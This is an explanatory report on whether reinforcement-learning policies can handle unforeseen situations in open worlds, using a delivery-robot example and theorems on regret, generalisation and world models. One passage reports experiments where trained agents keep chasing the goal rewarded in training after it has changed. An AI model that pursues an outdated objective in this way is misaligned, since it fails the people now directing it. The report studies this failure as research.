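# Can learned policies be complete and correct enough for unseen situations in open-world reinforcement learning?

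## What would it mean for a learned policy to be complete and correct?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent has observed. Developers usually do most of the training before the agent starts work, often in a simulator, because trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous. Once at work, the agent eventually meets something its training did not contain.

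Suppose a robot with wheels, a camera and an arm has learned by reinforcement learning in a simulated building to deliver parcels from an office mail room to people's desks, opening doors on the way. Robots already do similar work. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes field tests by Schulze and colleagues of a wheeled robot that passed through closed doors and rode lifts in a care home and a university building. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other.

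### Policies, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of the loop between agent and environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, the state includes its position, its battery, the parcel and every door. The actions are commands to the wheels and the arm, and the transition function describes the physics of floors and hinges. Each delivery is one episode, and the reward might be 1 when the parcel reaches the right desk and 0 otherwise.

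A policy's score is its return, the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value over the starting states. These quantities are all specific to one Markov decision process (MDP), so if the environment changes, for example because someone rehangs the doors, the same policy has a different value and another policy may be optimal.

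The robot does not see the whole state. A camera image of a door could come from many places in the building, each requiring a different action. Researchers call such a setting a partially observable MDP. They usually address it by giving the agent a memory, an internal state that the agent updates with every observation and the policy uses to choose actions. Unlike the memory, the policy's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, change only when a learning algorithm runs, and many deployed systems don't run one.

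An agent may learn more than one policy in training, and it may also learn value estimates or a model of how its actions affect the world. Here, "policy knowledge" means everything the agent learned before deployment that determines how it acts.

### Families of environments

One MDP describes one building. To describe new buildings, we can follow Kirk and colleagues and use a contextual MDP, which is a family of MDPs indexed by a context. The context is the settings, hidden or visible, that distinguish one MDP in the family from another. It stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. It can alter the rewards, the transitions, the starting states and what the agent observes, but not the set of actions. In their example of a self-driving car, the location affects where the car starts, the weather affects what it observes, the road surface affects how it moves, and the requested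 journey determines what counts as success. For the delivery robot, the context would include the floor plan, the hinges, the lighting and the destination.

In zero-shot transfer, the learning algorithm may interact only with a chosen set of training contexts, and the score is the policy's average return in a chosen set of test contexts, with no further training there. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, researchers typically train on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and test on the full range of levels. The difference between the training score and the test score is the generalisation gap. The gap is useful but should be read alongside the scores themselves, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly in training and testing and has a gap of about zero.

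The difficulty of the test depends on where its contexts come from. The easiest test draws them from the same source as the training contexts, as Procgen does. For example, a simulator might generate a new floor plan with the same procedure it used for the training ones.

The problem gets harder when the source of situations has shifted since training. The robot trained in simulated offices and now works in a hospital, with wider corridors, more people and dim light at night. The simulator could have generated these conditions, but training rarely or never included them.

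Other changes correspond to no setting. If the simulator's author never thought of doors with badge readers, no context in the family has one, so no training distribution will include one. Both the hospital and the badge reader are out of distribution, meaning the process that generates the training data would never, or almost never, produce them.

Whether a change counts as a shifted sample or an unlisted change depends more on the designers' list than on the physical change. A door that opens outwards is a shifted sample if hinge direction was a simulator setting and training favoured doors that open inwards, but an unlisted change if the simulator could only produce doors that open inwards. Much of the work on "open-ended" reinforcement learning still assumes a list. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes the setting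 as one where the set of possible environments is known during training and only the distribution over them is unknown or missing. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) points out that most methods need the full set of states and actions before learning begins.

### Open worlds and novelty

Research on open worlds starts from changes that nobody listed in advance. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, argued that every fielded system, whether hand-coded or trained from data, will meet situations where its expertise is "incomplete or incorrect". His example is an underwater vehicle with reliable expertise for one stretch of coast. When it enters a new region, unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, strong currents can drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent can degrade its batteries.

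In Langley's statement of the problem, the agent starts with expertise that supports acceptable performance over a range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have degraded that performance. It must work out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again. The limit on experience rules out relearning the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, which can need millions of runs, and there is no simulator of an unfamiliar place to run them in. Langley also assumes that the changes are fairly stable and affect only some aspects of the environment, so most of the old expertise still applies.

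That last assumption matters because no policy knowledge could suffice in a world where anything might change at any moment. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, complains that the phrase "open-world" has led some researchers to treat the problem as entirely unconstrained, which he thinks is unrealistic and does not follow. But he does reject two assumptions behind most trained agents: that the environment will not change in important ways, and that the agent's expertise will stay accurate.

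The field currently defines open-world AI as AI that deals with sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because the designers did not anticipate the conditions or the training data did not cover them (Holder, Langley and colleagues, *Introduction to open-world AI*, 2025). In this report, an open world is a setting where such changes can occur. *Introduction to open-world AI* notes that others use the term more narrowly, for instance for image classifiers that meet a class they have never seen. The opposite is the closed-world assumption, under which the agent has complete knowledge of its domain. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) observes that engineers often build robot planners on this assumption even though the robots work in an open world.

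A change of this sort counts as a novelty when it breaks an assumption that the agent's behaviour depends on. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, stress that novelty is therefore relative to the agent and the task. Repainting a corridor does not affect a robot that steers by laser rangefinder, but a robot that recognises corridors by colour may get lost. Holder and colleagues describe a research programme in which some agents that could not adapt were unharmed by certain types of novelty, because their methods did not depend on the details that had changed. So an unexpected change in the world does not by itself make a policy's knowledge insufficient.

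### Completeness

Langley's two adjectives name separate faults, and each suggests a property that good policy knowledge would have. Defining completeness as having an action for every input is useless for modern agents, because a neural network meets that definition automatically by producing an output for any numerical input. As Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) write in *Exactness at Inference*, a network "does not fail to answer" outside its training data. It performs the same operation there as on familiar input, and nothing in the output shows that the input is unfamiliar.

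They use a small example to show how inaccurate a network's output can be outside its training range. A network of ReLU units, whose output is a chain of straight segments, is trained on the curve x² for x between −3 and 3 and fits it closely there. Beyond x = 3, the network extends its last segment, roughly the line 6x − 9. It therefore predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and about 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900.

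Networks that take in images or text often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested such networks on eight datasets and found that predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. The constant was close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. They explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so its built-in constants dominate the output. There were exceptions, including inputs that an adversary had designed to mislead the network. Neither study was about policies, but policy networks consist of the same parts. In a strange corridor, the robot might get an extreme steering command or a bland average one, and either would have little to do with the corridor.

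Policy knowledge is complete if it gives a well-founded action, not just an output, in every situation the agent will meet. An action is well-founded if something the agent learned bears on the situation and favours that action. The agent need not have seen the situation before. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines meeting at zero, extends it with almost no error however far the input is from the training data. The network can represent the function, and the training data were enough to determine it. Similarly, a robot that has learned how room numbers are ordered may have good reason to turn left in a corridor it has never visited.

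A well-founded action can also be a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess then scores worse on average than abstaining, so the network falls back on abstaining as its constant output. Similarly, a robot can stop and call a colleague when it is lost. But a robot that stopped and called for help everywhere might count as complete even though it would never deliver a parcel.

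### Correctness

A learned policy is correct if its actions are near the best available in the environment the agent is actually in. Specifying the environment matters because "best" can mean two things when one policy has to serve many environments. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them. A policy is optimal in expectation if no other policy has a better average result over the distribution of environments. It is optimal in instance if it does as well in each environment as the best policy for that environment.

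Suppose that doors open with a push in 70% of buildings and with a pull in the other 30%, that the two kinds look identical, and that the robot gets one try. Always pushing is optimal in expectation, because it succeeds in 70% of buildings and no other policy does better on average. But it always fails in buildings with pull doors, where a policy made for those buildings would always succeed. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. Here it is 0 in the push buildings, 1 in the pull buildings and 0.3 on average. Ye and colleagues prove that for some families of environments no fixed policy can bring the average regret close to zero.

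Correctness in an open world has to be judged in each instance. If a robot can't open pull doors, its good average elsewhere doesn't help the people in a building that has them. Even the formal definition of instance optimality is more lenient than it sounds, since Ye and colleagues average the regret over the distribution of instances. If a policy fails completely in one building in a hundred, with a regret of 1, that adds only 0.01 to the average, so the policy can pass a tolerance of 0.02 while being worthless in that building.

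### Three changes to one building

Suppose first that the robot's own building changes because the company opens a new wing, with a corridor layout unlike anything in training. What the robot learned about the old corridors is still true, but it has learned nothing that applies to the new ones, so its knowledge is incomplete. Its actions there will probably be poor as well, but only because that knowledge is missing, and adding it would fix both problems.

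Next, a contractor rehangs a door so that it opens towards the robot instead of away from it. The robot still pushes, because pushing worked in training. Its knowledge is now incorrect but still complete, at least at first. After the push fails, the robot faces a door that did not move, and if that never happened in training, its knowledge is incomplete too. Incorrect knowledge can therefore lead an agent into situations that its knowledge doesn't cover.

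Finally, suppose the recipient moves to another desk and nobody tells the robot. It drives to the old desk without a mistake because its knowledge of the corridors and doors is still accurate. Only its estimate of where the reward lies is wrong. By the definition above, this is again a failure of correctness, since the best action in the present environment is to go somewhere else. Experiments show that trained agents can keep pursuing an old goal in this way. *ASPECT* (2026) reports tests in simulated rooms where the object that had earned the reward in training became a distractor and a new object became the target. A policy trained by a standard method still picked the old object about 80% of the time. In a simpler grid world, another standard agent picked the old object about 70% of the time and never picked the new one.

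The robot could discover the rehung door when the door will not move, but nothing in the corridor shows that the recipient has moved. To learn about the changed goal, the robot needs an instruction or a missing reward at the end of the trip. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards vary across contexts, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to solve them all. A dispatcher can provide this by sending the new room number. If the robot never trained on such a number, the instruction may also expose a gap in completeness.

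### How good is good enough

No robot will have perfect policy knowledge, and how much is enough depends on the job. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as a return that does not exceed a chosen success threshold, which leaves the threshold to whoever runs the robot. At the better of Schulze's two sites, about 11 runs in 100 failed. If each failure takes up five minutes of a porter's time, a hundred deliveries add a little under an hour of work, which an office might accept. The same success rate is far too low if the parcels are urgent medicines or if a failed run can leave a fire door blocked.

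A single number is rarely enough to judge whether a policy is correct, because some errors are more serious than others. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for deciding whether a robot policy is fit to deploy, sets five conditions that must all be met: a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3%, no collisions, and limits on missed grasps and on time. A policy can therefore pass despite some failed grasps, but a single collision disqualifies it. Langley's problem statement also leaves room for error, since it requires acceptable rather than optimal performance.

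### Policies with memory

In the example with push and pull doors, the robot had only one try. With a second try and a memory, it can recover from a wrong first action. It pushes, the door stays shut, the memory records this, and the policy then pulls. If the memory persists, the robot pulls the next door straight away. The robot has adapted, in the sense that its behaviour changed in response to what it observed after deployment, although the network's weights did not change. In a building with pull doors, its regret falls from the reward for the whole delivery to the reward lost through one failed push.

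Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot transfer lets the policy depend on the full history of the episode but counts only that episode's return, so anything the agent works out has to raise the return before the episode ends. Other researchers let the memory persist across several episodes in the same context. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes this setup, in which the hidden context stays fixed while the network's internal state accumulates evidence about it. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers pre-trained agents that solve new tasks this way, taking their own history of observations and actions as an extra input.

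A policy with memory can therefore change its behaviour even though its weights are fixed, and it can perform close to the best possible in many environments that no single policy without memory could handle together. But the robot learned to pull after a failed push because some training doors needed a pull. If every simulated door opened with a push, the robot had no reason to learn to connect a stuck door with pulling, and it may keep pushing.

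## Can a fixed policy be optimal in an environment it has never explored?

Suppose two equally likely environments offer the same two actions, A and B. In the first, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An episode consists of a single action, and the agent can't tell the environments apart beforehand. A policy that picks A with probability q has an expected reward of q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second, which averages to 1/2 for any q. The best policy for each environment gets a reward of 1, so every fixed policy has an average regret of 1/2.

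More training would not help, because the agent already knows everything about the two environments except which one it is in. It can find that out by trying A once, and if it remembers the result, it picks the right action from then on. Over 100 episodes, such an agent loses 1/2 on average, while a fixed policy loses 50.

### When no good fixed policy exists

Ye and colleagues give a formula for each of their two kinds of optimality. They write V for the value of a policy in an environment M that comes from a distribution D. A policy π is ε-optimal in expectation if

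E[V(π\*_D, M) − V(π, M)] ≤ ε,

and ε-optimal in instance if

E[V(π\*_M, M) − V(π, M)] ≤ ε.

Here π\*_D is the policy with the best average over D, and π\*_M is the best policy for M. In the two-action example, every policy has a gap of 0 under the expectation formula and 1/2 under the instance formula.

Their impossibility result applies to agents that cannot interact with the new environment before they are scored. For some families of environments, and any distribution that gives the whole family positive probability, there is a number ε₀ > 0 such that every policy has an average regret of at least ε₀. The proof uses environments with opposed best actions, as in the example. In some discrete families, ε₀ is at least 1/2, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 1. It can be higher. If ten environments are equally likely and each has a different winning action, a fixed policy earns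 1/10 on average, so its average regret is 9/10.

The result holds however long the agent trains. It assumes that the environments have the same states and actions, and that the policy acts only on the current state and the step number. It may not hold for a policy with memory if the episode leaves time to try an action first.

### How much training helps an agent that can keep learning

An agent can also keep learning over K episodes in one unknown environment, with its total regret as the score. Ye and colleagues compared learners that know exactly how likely each environment is, as they would after perfect pre-training, with a learner that knows only K. They prove that for one family of environments, this knowledge reduces regret by a factor of at most 16 as K grows, and they conjecture that the true factor could be close to 1.

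The reason is that the information from training is fixed, while the information the agent needs grows with the number of episodes. Early on, training matters a lot. If A is the right action in 90% of environments, an agent that knows this has an average regret of 0.1 on its first try, against 0.5 for one that tosses a coin. After thousands of episodes, most of what the agent knows about the environment comes from the environment itself. (The two-action game is too easy for the theorem to apply, since one trial ends the regret. In the theorem's family the total keeps growing.)

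Results are better for a fixed number of episodes. Ye and colleagues designed an algorithm called policy collection-elimination. Before deployment, it samples environments, trains a near-optimal policy for each, and tests every policy in every sampled environment. It keeps a small set of policies that together handle almost all the sampled environments, along with the return expected from each policy. After deployment, it runs the policy with the highest expected return. If the average return differs from the expected return by more than a margin, which shrinks as episodes accumulate, it drops that policy and tries the next. A delivery robot could carry separate policies for push, pull and sliding doors, and discard any that fail in its new building.

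The algorithm's total regret over K episodes is at most of the order of √(C·K·log²K) + C, where C is the smallest number of environments that together make up at least 1 − 1/√K of the probability (99% for 10,000 episodes). Without pre-training, the usual bound is of the order of √(S·A·H·K), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. With 10,000 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and C = 20 common types of building, pre-training lowers the bound by a factor of √(5,000,000/20), or 500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

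This doesn't contradict the factor of 16, because C depends on K. A longer deployment has to allow for rarer environments, so if the family has infinitely many environments, C can keep rising and the advantage can fade. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the worst distribution, of the order of √(C·K) or K, whichever is smaller, so no algorithm can improve much on theirs in general.

### Guarantees for the average environment

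An agent that can't learn after deployment can still achieve a good average value across environments. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates a model of each sampled environment and looks for the policy with the best average value across them. While learning, it adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. It has at least a 2/3 probability of finding a policy within ε of the best average, and repeated runs can raise that probability.

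The algorithm needs a number of training environments proportional to log N/ε², where N is roughly the number of distinct policies in the class it searches and ε is the tolerance. For a smooth policy with d adjustable parameters, log N is roughly proportional to d. A policy with 1,000 parameters and a tolerance of 0.1 would need about 100,000 environments, and halving the tolerance would take about four times as many. This is the same rate as in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. But training on this many environments only brings the policy close to the best compromise, and even a perfect compromise loses 1/2 in the two-action game. Where a large regret is unacceptable, Ye and colleagues advise training in an environment close to the target rather than in a diverse set.

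In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only recorded data and can't practise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that each record must be labelled with the environment it came from. Without those labels, the merged data look exactly like data from a single "average" environment, and the best policy for that average can be a bad one.

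Their example has two equally likely environments and three actions. Each of the two outer actions gives a reward of 1 in one environment and -1 in the other, but the records include it only where the reward is 1. The middle action gives 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, but the records include it only where the reward is 0. An agent that learns from the merged records therefore prefers the outer actions, even though their average reward across the two environments is 0 and the middle action's is 0.5.

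With labels, Wang and colleagues can prove guarantees for two algorithms. Both evaluate policies pessimistically in each environment by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated value, so that actions the data barely cover do not raise a policy's score. The remaining shortfall from the best average has two parts. The first falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of environments in the data. The second depends on how well each environment's data cover the actions the best policy would take there. A thousand more recordings from the same office can reduce only the second part. These guarantees again concern the average, and Wang and colleagues note that Ye's impossibility result carries over to recorded data.

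### When a good policy exists but is too hard to find

In the cases so far, no single policy is optimal in every environment. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that learning can be intractable even when such a policy exists.

A natural way to measure the similarity of two environments with the same states and actions is to bound how much they differ. For any action in any state, their rewards differ by at most ξᵣ and their transition probabilities by at most ξₜ. A classical result, the simulation lemma, then shows that any policy's value over H steps differs between the two environments by at most (ξᵣ + ξₜ)·H. Over 100 steps, if ξᵣ and ξₜ are both 0.0001, a policy's value changes by at most 0.02, so an agent can learn in one environment and use the result in the other. If both are 0.01, the limit is 2, which is too loose to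 be useful when values lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues show that finding a good policy can take exponentially many queries even when one policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment. They construct environments with identical, deterministic transitions and rewards that differ by on the order of 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the agent can query any state without having to travel there. Even so, finding a policy within 1/4 of the best average that a simple linear policy can achieve may take on the order of A^H or 2^d queries, whichever is smaller, where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries.

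The construction is a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. Small differences in reward are enough to hide the one path that works in every environment. Solving a single environment is quick but doesn't reveal that path. Malik and colleagues get the same result when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly. They also extend it to agents that are allowed to explore the new environment. If training lets such an agent solve the new environment substantially faster than starting from scratch, the training itself may have needed exponentially many queries.

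A stronger kind of similarity removes the difficulty, at least in a simple setting. Suppose one policy is near-optimal in every environment from every state, not just from the start. For the delivery robot, this would mean that wherever it is, even after a wrong turn, the same next move is good in all the buildings. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, Malik and colleagues' algorithm can build a good policy one step at a time, however much the rewards differ. At each step, it samples environments, tries every action, estimates the best return available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average estimate.

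The number of environments sampled at each step is (H²/ε²)·log(2HA/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 50 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 2.1 million. That number is large, but it grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps. Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one. They expect the necessary and sufficient condition to lie somewhere between their two kinds of similarity.

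### How limited training hides part of the state

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why standard training can miss a good policy even when one is available. The paper describes a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. After enough practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so it learns to use the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have worked better.

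The map shows this robot where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read every new map, which has the same effect as hiding the location. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an "epistemic POMDP", a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part is whatever training left uncertain. It starts with a probability distribution over possible environments, which is updated on the training data. Each episode then draws one environment from the updated distribution and keeps it fixed, and the agent sees the state but not which environment it is in. If the initial distribution was right, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the real test, so the best policy for the POMDP is the best that anyone could do with that training.

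Such a policy usually has a memory. Ghosh and colleagues show why with a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names its category. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent must guess again, while a right guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Suppose that after training, the agent assigns a new picture probabilities of 0.6 for "shirt", 0.3 for "coat" and 0.1 for "dress".

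Suppose an agent must keep guessing a label until it is right, and the label is "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with probability 0.3 and "dress" with probability 0.1. An agent that always guesses the most likely label is right on the first try 60% of the time and otherwise repeats "shirt" forever. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses can try "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". It needs 0.6·1 + 0.3·2 + 0.1·3 = 1.5 guesses on average, which is the best possible.

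Without a memory, the agent can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can guess at random. If it picks a label with probability π, it takes 1/π guesses on average to hit that label, so the overall average is 0.6/π₁ + 0.3/π₂ + 0.1/π₃. Guessing in proportion to the beliefs gives an average of 3, no better than picking all three labels equally often. The average is lowest when the agent guesses in proportion to the square roots of the beliefs, which means "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%. It then takes (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)², or about 2.68 guesses.

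Standard algorithms don't find either of these solutions. Ghosh and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures it kept repeating its first guess, even when it was wrong, because training had given it no reason to prepare for a mistake. It did worse than a version that guessed at random after one mistake and an agent that used elimination, although all three did equally well on the training pictures.

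A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment the agent considers possible and still do badly on average. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of these environments and −200 per step in the other 1%. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of the environments but gives an average reward of −1.01 per step across all of them. Taking it half the time and otherwise doing nothing halves that loss, and always doing nothing gives an average reward of 0.

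The best policy may even avoid every action that is optimal in one of the possible environments. In another of Ghosh's constructions, one action gives a reward of 1 in environment X and -2 in environment Y, a second action does the reverse, and waiting gives 0 in both. If X and Y are equally likely, an agent without memory should always wait, even though waiting is not optimal in either. So an agent can't learn to wait by training an expert for each environment and choosing among the experts' actions.

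Adding randomness to every decision, as many training methods do to encourage exploration, is not a general remedy either. Suppose a tree has ten successive left-or-right choices, with the reward at either the far left or the far right. A policy that picks a side at random and sticks to it finds the reward half the time, while one that chooses at random at every branch finds it once in 1,024 attempts on average. Only the first choice should be random, because the only uncertainty is which side holds the reward.

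To approximate this, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies together, each on its own random sample of the training levels. Where the different samples lead the policies to disagree, the training data probably don't determine which action is best. A penalty keeps the policies from differing too much. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, so it can still choose an action that only one policy favors.

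Ghosh and colleagues tested this method, LEEP, on four Procgen games with the usual 200 training levels. On new levels, it clearly beat PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP's did not. Training four policies without the penalty helped less, so some of the gain came from the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues describe four samples as a crude approximation of the agent's uncertainty, and the combined policy still has no memory.

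### What an agent must know to do well everywhere

Another group of theorems works backwards. They assume that an agent already does well across many conditions and ask what it must have learned.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers changes to the environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others and how strongly, so it can predict the result of changing one of them. Suppose a robot has learned that wet floors and warning signs go together, and slows down when it sees a sign. Someone then takes the signs away and tells the robot. To choose a sensible speed, the robot has to know that removing a sign doesn't dry the floor. It can't learn this from data that only show signs and wet floors occurring together.

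Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of such changes, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. One can extract the model by presenting the agent with different mixtures of changes and noting where its preferred decision flips. These points determine the model's structure and probabilities. The model is exact if the agent has zero regret, and for small regrets its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

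The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of local changes to any variable in the environment, and it knows which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem leaves out some finely balanced exceptional cases. The main restriction is that the agent's decision cannot affect the environment state that determines its reward. This fits a doctor's diagnosis but excludes ordinary MDPs, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to MDPs because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

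Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover sequences of actions, but with changing goals in a single unchanging environment. Their agent receives a goal such as "reach this state, then that one". It succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability on every goal of up to n steps, where a step is a subgoal and may take many actions. They prove that anyone who can query the agent can recover the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition of probability P, the error is at most

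√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The robot's choices between two tasks can reveal how often a door opens when pushed. In one task, the robot turns left, then pushes the door 100 times, and succeeds if the door opens at most k times. In the other, the robot turns right first and succeeds if the door opens more than k times in 100 pushes. A competent robot picks the task it is more likely to complete, so its first turn shows which task that is. If it switches from right to left as k rises past 90, the door opens about 90% of the time. For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.14 for an agent that handles goals of 11 steps and 0.045 for goals of 101 steps.

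The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a door jams once in a hundred pushes, the permitted error in that probability for goals of 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet a high standard on long tasks while treating the jam as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

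The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't randomise and that the environment is finite and fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities and a path from any state to any other. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method still recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided their average regret was low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments, if the failure rate δ is below 1/2. Its proof for the deterministic case also needs far fewer goals.

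Cifuentes's result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and there is no penalty for taking too long. Wandering at random is then good enough, and the agent only has to know which of two outcomes is likelier at the start. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that a time penalty might make the theorem false.

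These results limit what a fixed policy can achieve in an unexplored place. A robot with no information about how a new wing works could do well on every long errand there only by luck. Richens and colleagues conclude that where agents can't feasibly learn a model in advance, "some amount of online learning will be necessary". They also show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because it requires knowing what causes what. But the robot can gain that knowledge elsewhere. If the new wing has the same doors and numbering as the old one, the robot may already have most of what it needs.

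### How shared structure changes the answer

The impossibility results of Ye and Malik concern families of environments constructed to be hard. They don't show that real offices, roads or kitchens form such a family. Ghosh and colleagues note that if one policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the training data, the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. A fixed policy can then be optimal the first time the agent enters an environment.

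Weaker structure also helps. If the two-action example includes a sign that points to the right action 90% of the time in both environments, a fixed policy that follows the sign earns 0.9 instead of 0.5. If the sign is always right, the policy has zero regret. Doors often have such signs, such as a plate to push or a handle to pull. Ye's bound also improves when a few kinds of environment are common and the rest become exponentially rarer. C then grows only with the logarithm of K, so a modest set of stored policies covers nearly every case.

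The agent still has to discover the structure. Malik and colleagues give the example of driving in different countries, where the traffic signs look different but mean the same thing. If the agent could translate each sign into its meaning, the countries would plausibly be similar enough for the paper's positive result to apply. But such a translation is rarely available in advance, and the paper's lower bound implies that learning one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

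The structure must also hold in the new environment. Ye and Wang assume that this environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. If the agent in the two-action game moves to a place where the sign is wrong 90% of the time, following the sign earns 0.1 on average, less than choosing at random.

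## How much does training on many environments help?

Ye and colleagues' guarantee for the average environment can require 100,000 training environments. Nobody can send a delivery robot through that many real buildings, so developers generate varied environments, usually in a simulator. How they generate them largely determines which unseen buildings the robot can handle.

### Where the variety comes from

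In procedural generation, a program builds each environment from a random number. A generator for offices might choose how many rooms to build, connect them with corridors, add doors and pick a desk for the parcel. The same number always produces the same office, so researchers can keep some numbers for training and others for testing. A policy trained on enough of these offices should cope with most others from the same generator, because a rule that works in thousands of random samples will probably work in the next one. This reasoning doesn't apply to offices the generator can't build.

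Domain randomisation applies the idea to physics and appearance. Before each episode, the simulator draws settings such as friction, weight, lighting and wall texture from ranges that a developer chose. None of the simulated worlds has to match reality. If training covered friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, a real floor at 0.6 is within the range the policy trained on, at least for friction. A freshly waxed floor at 0.2 falls outside that range, so training didn't prepare the policy for it. Wider ranges cover more floors, but a policy that can't detect how slippery the floor is has to move at one compromise speed, which may be too slow for most of them.

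Data augmentation changes only what the agent observes. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) painted rectangles of random sizes and colours over the images of a video game. The rectangles don't change the best action, so the policy learns not to rely on any one patch of the image. This should help in contexts that differ from the training ones in a similar way, for instance when someone hangs a poster in a corridor. It can't prepare a robot for a door that opens the other way, because that changes the best action.

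An automatic curriculum chooses training environments based on how the agent is doing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests two such curricula. In prioritised level replay, a program samples levels from a generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent only on those. As the agent masters a stored level, its regret there falls and another level replaces it. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that give high regret. Both methods can make the agent train often on difficulties that were originally rare. Prioritised level replay is still limited to levels the generator happens to produce, and ACCEL to levels its edits can reach.

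### How many levels are enough

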